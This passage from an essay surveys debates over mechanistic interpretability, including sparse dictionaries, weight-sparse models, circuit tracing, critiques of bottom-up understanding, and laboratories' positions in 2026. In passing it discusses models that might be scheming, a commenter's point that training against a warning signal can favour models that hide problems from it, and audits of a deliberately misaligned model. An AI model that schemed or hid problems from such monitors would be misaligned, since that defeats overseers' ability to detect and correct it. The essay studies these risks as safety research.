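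Marks supports practical tests but would choose different ones. Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unexpected problems, and most of the rest to overseeing a model's reasoning when no data isolates the unwanted part. For example, a model that says what it believes might give the same answers, on all the available examples, as one that says what it thinks the user believes. A linear probe can't learn the difference from those examples, but someone who understood the relevant latents might see it. This use requires good latents for a few concepts, not a complete list. Another researcher replied that they doubted this problem would arise often if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

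### Full understanding by other methods

Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's 2024 dictionary paper, defended the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger shows much more and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Similarly, two explanations of a model's behaviour may predict the same outputs, especially if one of them is that the model is scheming, and only examining its internal workings would show which is right. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will fail on future models.

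To meet Gao's standard for understanding a model, predictions from written explanations would have to replace its real activity, as in the 2024 test on GPT-2 small, but without hurting its performance. Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests so far. Gao takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room for measurable progress, but it also shows that full understanding is far away.

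#### Weight-sparse models

OpenAI's main alternative is to train models that are easier to understand from the start. In a weight-sparse model, most connection weights are zero, so each part interacts with few others. Researchers can then more easily trace a circuit, the group of connected parts that carries out a particular task.

Gao compares these circuits with a well-known one that researchers found in 2022. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between tokens, and each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels for one simple behaviour. The weight-sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because OpenAI trained its models to be interpretable while the 2022 researchers worked on an existing model.

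Gao says that this method cannot scale to frontier models. A more realistic goal is a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, which had about 117 million parameters, roughly 1/1,500 of GPT-3's count. Gao hopes that recurring patterns in such a model would help researchers find more efficient methods for larger ones. It might also be possible to link a sparse model to a small part of an existing model's behaviour. Google DeepMind is less hopeful and sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough for frontier use.

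#### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into simple parts, aiming for only a few to matter for any one input. Both Gao and Goodfire consider it promising. A dictionary describes what a model represents. Enumerative safety would also require a description of what the model does with those representations, which parameter decomposition is meant to provide.

Splitting a model's weights into parts would not automatically take fewer resources than training a sparse dictionary. If each part is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, then a part of a d × d weight matrix takes 2d numbers to store, the same as one latent. Any reduction would therefore have to come from needing fewer parts than latents. Goodfire describes the technique as being in its very early days.

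#### Grouping latents into manifolds

Methods for finding feature manifolds could shorten the list of latents to interpret by treating many latents as one curve or surface. Bhalla and colleagues' grouping method starts from a trained dictionary, so it adds to the compute the dictionary already requires.

Rare concepts would be a particular problem at frontier scale. If two unrelated latents are each active once in a million tokens, they will be active together by chance about once in a trillion. Researchers would need many trillions of tokens to notice that such a pair is active together less often than expected by chance, far more than the 570 billion that a billion-latent dictionary might need for training. They could find pairs that are active together unusually often with much less text.

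#### Tracing circuits in large models

Gao describes Anthropic's circuit tracing as an approach that gives up some rigour to work on frontier models. It uses cross-layer transcoders to follow how latents influence each other on a given prompt. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, which presented this work in 2025, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short, simple prompts. A person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, a thousand prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work.

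#### Whether full understanding is possible

The most serious objection came from a commenter on Gao's essay. A frontier model contains so much detail about the world that no person could hold it all in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would mean ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If the goal is only to get more reliable answers, the commenter asked, how does it differ from the pragmatic programme?

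Another commenter pointed out that when developers choose or train models using a simple warning signal, they favour models that don't trigger it, including ones that hide the problem. Deeper understanding could let developers correct the cause, and might be harder for a model to evade. This makes ambitious research worth funding even if it never leads to complete understanding, which Gao admits might be impossible.

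Gao moved from a 16-million-latent dictionary to small sparse models. In the essay, Gao emphasises simpler circuits and stricter tests and doesn't argue from the number of latents or the compute they require, so the essay doesn't support the view that scaling estimates prompted the move.

### Doubts about building up from the parts

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott reject the assumption that researchers should start with a model's smallest parts. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. Large systems have patterns that are easier to see at a higher level.

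They also doubt that an explanation could be both accurate and short. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model probably wouldn't need to be so large. A summary could leave out unusual cases, but the risks are often in those cases.

Hendrycks and Hiscott base this argument on the nature of complex systems and on the field's record. A popular method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave nearly the same results after researchers had randomised layers of the network. A DeepMind team spent months finding a circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model, and the circuit worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't use the scaling estimates, which would have strengthened their argument, because a billion-latent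 dictionary for one layer would have 25 trillion parameters and be much larger than the model it was meant to explain.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 later showed that such methods can be useful without a detailed account of the model.

However, a complete explanation doesn't have to fit in a paragraph or in anyone's memory. People use databases and maps by looking up the part they need. Goodfire adds that biologists have learned a lot about complex systems by studying them at several levels, and AI researchers can also measure and change every part of a model. High-level methods usually require someone to choose a concept first, so they are less suited to finding problems nobody has thought of. Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent"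 seems too harsh, because dictionaries have helped with discoveries such as a model's plans for a rhyme. Their doubts about complete explanations are more convincing.

### Where the laboratories stand in late 2026

Anthropic still uses sparse dictionaries but is also developing other ways to read activations. In 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still described the field's programme as opening the black box and understanding "all its pieces". In its recent technical work, Anthropic has focused more on making the pieces it can find easier to use.

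In June 2026, Anthropic called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour. Its researchers typically start with a conversation in which a model did something worrying, look for the latents that were active, and use those latents to monitor other conversations or trace the cause. Their main complaint is that they have too much to read, because even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words.

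In one experiment, researchers averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training the dictionary. If 100 latents are active at a time, this leaves investigators with 100 activations to read for a 1,000-token answer instead of 100,000. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the averaged latents as the better description of the turn 77% of the time. But it could use them to pick the right turn from a set of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary latents, which often preserve specific phrases. Averaging therefore helps with broad behaviour but loses detail, and a rare concept that appears on a single token could easily disappear.

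A larger departure came in May 2026, when Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary language without needing labelled examples (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Kantamneni had previously helped lead the comparison of dictionaries on 113 tasks, and Marks is also a coauthor. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that its earlier tools had taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves".

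Written descriptions avoid the question of width, because a sentence can describe a Belgian dentist without a separate latent for the combination. Anthropic reports that AI agents using the method did better than other approaches at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to the model's training data. In the 2025 auditing game, the team without the training data had failed. But written descriptions don't provide a list to check, and a description could leave out an important detail. The method is therefore better suited to searching for problems than to guaranteeing there are none.

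In July, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which gives another reason to think that some concepts matter more than others. The paper is about representations that a model can put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. If a model's deliberate plans mostly pass through such a workspace, researchers might be able to monitor those plans without cataloguing the model's other representations, but they would still miss harmful behaviour that arises from more automatic processing.

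The other three laboratories' positions are less recent or less official.

| Laboratory | Main direction | Place of sparse dictionaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Practical safety problems, using the simplest method that works | A tool for discovery. It released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, the same month that Gao published the case for ambitious research |
| OpenAI | Weight-sparse models and their circuits, according to Gao | No central role in Gao's plan, which is a personal view and not company policy |
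| Goodfire | Scalable methods for understanding, debugging and designing models | One method among several. Its 2026 experiments made training them cheaper |

Google DeepMind's and Gao's statements date from late 2025, and either laboratory may have changed its plans since. Of the four, only Google DeepMind has explicitly given up on complete reverse-engineering, and it still publishes dictionaries for other researchers. Neither Gao's essay nor the plans that Google DeepMind and Goodfire published in 2025 set a target of a billion latents.
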